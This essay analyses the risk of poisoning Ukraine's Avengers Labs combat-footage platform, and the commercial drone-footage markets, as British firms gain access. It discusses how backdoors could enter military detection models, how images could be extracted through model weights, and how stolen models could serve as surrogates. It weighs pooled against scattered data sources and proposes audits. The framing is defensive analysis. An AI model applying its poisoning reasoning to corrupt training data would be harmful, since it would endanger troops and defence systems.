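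Britain signed an AI agreement with Ukraine on 24 August 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) described Britain as the first international partner to gain access to Avengers Labs. Livingstone's *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reported that a month later the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that must work with poor communications or without satellite navigation. More than 30 Ukrainian companies were already using it, and three of the developments tested there had reached the battlefield, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*.

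However, at least one other ally received Ukrainian combat data before Britain. Livingstone notes earlier sharing, and *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a partnership announced in April that promised German partners data from DELTA and other systems. The closed platform would not protect any copies that left Ukraine under earlier arrangements.

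The British firms increase the exposure, though perhaps less than critics fear. Suppose each company has 20 people with access, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of working for an enemy or losing control of an account, as in the earlier example of write access. With 30 companies, the chance of at least one such case is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45 per cent. Twelve more companies raise it to 57 per cent, so most of the risk existed before any foreign company joined. A hostile user who can only read the data also can't poison the pool.

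### What users can see, upload and take away

CEPA describes each company receiving data tailored to its needs, while the government keeps control of the full database. Resolution 310 forbids direct access that would let a company extract, copy or transfer the contents. The ministry also anonymises the data and releases them after a delay, to protect troops who are still fighting. It remains unclear whether engineers can look through individual frames or only run a training program on them. An engineer who can't see the frames would not be able to notice a wrong label.

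Companies can bring in their own models to train and test. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether they can also add pictures or correct labels, and for poisoning this may be the most important unanswered question about the platform. Letting developers send corrections back would be a natural response to the complaints about label quality, but it would give each company that did so write access to data that all the others use. Having the ministry's own staff approve corrections would reduce that danger.

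The footage has to stay inside the platform, but trained models must be able to leave in some form, because developments from the platform are already in use at the front. A dishonest developer could in principle train a model to memorise pictures and take them out in its weights. The amount would be small, since a 40-megabyte detector can hold at most 200 pictures of 200 kilobytes each, and fewer if it still has to work as a detector.

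A trained model is more valuable to a poisoner as a surrogate. Someone who stole one from a company's office, or recovered it from a crashed drone, would have a model that had learned from the real archive. The ban on downloads protects the pictures, but the model contains much of what a poisoner would want from them. Resolution 310 counts AI models as military goods, and their transfer abroad remains subject to Ukrainian export controls, though these would deter a careless company more than a thief.

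### Undisclosed checks

The public descriptions of the two platforms don't cover how the ministry checks its frames for poisoning. Outsiders don't know who labels the frames, whether a second person confirms each label, whether anybody signs the results, or whether the ministry scans finished models for backdoors before releasing them.

Two of the known safeguards for soldiers also affect these checks. The delay before release gives the ministry time to compare new frames with other evidence, for instance to check whether a gun in a drone video was a decoy. But anonymisation may remove the time, place and unit that a developer would need to trace false labels to one source. The ministry could protect soldiers and still allow tracing by replacing those details with code numbers. A developer could then discover that batch 417 made a model worse without learning which brigade had filmed it.

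DELTA poses another problem because it supplies most of the training frames, and a detector trained on those frames analyses its video. If the detector's output also served as draft labels for new frames, a detector that missed marked tanks would leave them unlabelled in the next training set unless a person labelled them. The ministry has not said that it labels frames this way, but many developers do because it saves time.

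### Footage for sale

Allies can also buy combat footage. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence launched a library of more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war, available to NATO and Ukrainian users (Zavadska, 2026, *Half a Million Hours of Ukraine Drone Footage Added to AI Dataset*). Taking one frame from each second would produce 1.8 billion pictures, 360 times as many as Avengers Labs holds. Watching the whole library at normal speed would take 250 people a year.

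Enabled Intelligence also holds the large NGA labelling contract, so customers who think they are using separate sources may depend on the same staff. An employee recruited by an adversary might, in the right position, be able to affect both a commercial library and labels for American military programmes. This risk doesn't imply any fault in the company's work.

MIT Technology Review reported on 4 September 2026 that the wider market is loosely regulated. An enemy could sell mostly genuine clips in such a market through a front company, without breaking into anything. A buyer would need a record of each clip's provenance, which resellers often have no reason to keep.

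An army can still use bought footage to test models trained on a government pool, if the footage was filmed and labelled by different people from those who made the pool. The model's answers would then disagree with the footage's labels where the pool has the same false label in its training and test pictures, an error the pool's own test would miss.

### One pool or many sources

Using separate data sources spreads the risk that a guarded common pool concentrates. Suppose 40 companies each train one model, and every source has a 5 per cent chance of carrying a bad batch that poisons any model trained on it. If all 40 companies use one pool, an average of two models will be poisoned, but the outcome will be either none or all 40. If each company buys from a different seller, the average is still two, but the chance of at least one poisoned model is 87 per cent and the chance that all 40 are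 poisoned is practically zero.

An army would usually rather lose two kinds of drone than take a 5 per cent chance of losing 40. However, a pool is easier to guard. If 2,000 hours are available for checking data, checkers can spend all of them on one pooled archive, while 40 companies with separate sources would have 50 hours each. If the extra checking cuts the pool's risk to 1 per cent, the average number of poisoned models falls to 0.4, although one bad batch could still reach all 40 companies.

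The pool also makes recovery easier. The ministry knows which companies hold licences and could warn them on the same day. If the platform records which frames each model used, its records can be used to identify the models that need retraining. A seller of footage may know its own customers but lose track of the footage after the first resale. The market may also be less varied than it looks, because several sellers may offer the same clip under different names. One bad batch could then reach many models without anyone knowing they shared it.

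Scattering data also reduces model performance. Euromaidan Press quotes an analyst who describes Russia's battlefield data systems as a "patchwork", used mostly at higher levels of command. A single bad batch might therefore reach fewer Russian models, but Russian developers also have less organised data to learn from. A shared pool looks safer than an unregulated market if its owner records who used which frames and tests the models on images from elsewhere.

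A poisoned batch of data would do less harm in some of the British uses than in others. One of the first pilot projects combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders at military bases. Poisoned data might cause the system to miss an intruder, but a guard or a camera could still catch the intrusion. Britain is also considering using the data for decision support and target identification, according to a defence source cited in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026). A false label could do much more harm in those roles, which would justify a separately trained second model.

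### Law, contracts and advice

Most of the rules that bind suppliers concern who may receive data or models. Far fewer concern whether the data are sound.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it does about poison |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Ukraine's Resolution 310 | Vets companies and bans copying |
| Law | Ukraine's Resolution 875 | Controls transfers of military goods and technology abroad |
| Law | Sections 1512 and 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 | Order the Department of Defense to address poisoning in its policy and its rules for contractors |
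| Contract | Avengers Labs access agreement | Provides for monitoring and liability |
| Contract | Terms of British defence competitions | Depends on the terms of each competition |
| Political commitment | British–Ukrainian declaration | Promises joint assurance without a legal duty |
| Advice | NSA guidance | Recommends provenance records, signatures and screening |

Ukraine's rules on transfers changed on 8 July 2026, when Resolution 875 took effect. Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) describes it as a simplified procedure for sending military goods, dual-use goods and related technologies abroad under martial law. The government still oversees transfers that might affect national security. An export licence can keep a model from going to the wrong country, but a poisoned model can still be licensed for export to an approved one.

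The access agreement under Resolution 310 must cover confidentiality, monitoring, liability and the use of subcontractors, according to Asters. None of the required terms the firm lists would oblige a company to report a suspicious frame or test its finished model for a backdoor, but the ministry could add these duties to individual agreements without new legislation. It could also require subcontractors to meet the same conditions, since vetting a company offers little protection if another firm does the work.

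In the United States, sections 1512 and 1513 impose duties on the Department of Defense, so a labelling company has no new duty until the department writes one into the company's contract. No such clause appears to be public yet. Section 1513 is supposed to extend the contractor certification scheme to AI, but that scheme was designed mainly to keep sensitive information confidential. The extension will not protect the integrity of training data unless the new requirements also cover labels and data history. In early December 2026, Congress was still working on the fiscal 2027 defence bill, which could change these duties.

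Britain relies heavily on contract terms. The *Competition Document* from UKDI, the defence ministry's innovation agency, refers bidders to standard conditions and a Supplier Assurance Questionnaire. The ministry has also opened a competition for computer vision on drones in which it judges suppliers on how well their models perform rather than on written proposals alone. Performance tests are good at exposing exaggerated claims, but they are unlikely to reveal a backdoor unless they happen to include its trigger. Nothing public links this competition to Avengers Labs, but Britain would face the same problem if it bought a model from that platform on performance alone.

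The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, the text of the August 2026 agreement, promises "trusted safeguards" on data and joint work on assurance, meaning evidence that a system can be relied on. But it states that it creates no legal obligations, so it doesn't legally require anyone to check data. Further arrangements were to follow within a few months and could include binding duties to do so.

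EU law adds little for weapons because the AI Act exempts military systems, but the exemption ends if a company sells the same system for civilian use. This could matter for products such as the fibre-optic sensor, which the British government hopes will also protect airports and railways. A civilian buyer in the EU might then have a legal right to information about the training data, while a military buyer would have to negotiate for it. NATO's AI strategy commits governments to principles for responsible use, but a company takes on duties only when a government or a NATO agency writes them into a contract.

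### An audit that would settle the dispute

Auditors could measure the benefit of sharing by training the same detector several times, first on public pictures alone and then with 100,000, one million and five million Ukrainian frames added. They would test each version on new combat footage labelled by different people. If accuracy hardly improved after the first million frames, the ministry could give each company much less data with little loss of performance. If accuracy kept rising, that would be much stronger evidence for wide access than the 70 per cent figure.

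Auditors could measure the risk by trying to get harmless imitations of poisoned data past the checks. They would insert 100 altered batches into a copy of the pool, so that no working model learned from them, and offer 100 similar batches to commercial libraries whose managers had agreed to the test. They would then count how many batches passed the checks and how many models each one would have reached.

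Both counts, batches missed and models reached, are necessary. Suppose the pool missed five batches and each would have reached 40 models, for a total of 200 cases of a model training on poisoned data. If the libraries missed 60 batches but sold each to only three customers, who each trained one model, the total would be 180. The pool would have missed one-twelfth as many batches as the libraries, but the overall exposure would be slightly higher.

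The auditors should also check labels source by source. If 1 per cent of one labeller's answers were deliberately false, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. For 200 labellers, that means rechecking 60,000 frames, which would take about 1,000 hours at a minute each. The check would not reveal clean-label poison, and a few false answers would not prove intent. But a labeller whose mistakes were all tanks labelled as trucks would deserve a closer look than one whose mistakes followed no pattern.

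Finally, the auditors could pick a random batch and ask the platform's operators to name every model trained on it. They should run the same test on a commercial seller. An operator who can answer within an hour can contain a bad batch, but one who needs a month may have to tell every customer to stop using their models. Ukraine and Britain could publish the totals from all these tests without revealing any footage or filter settings.
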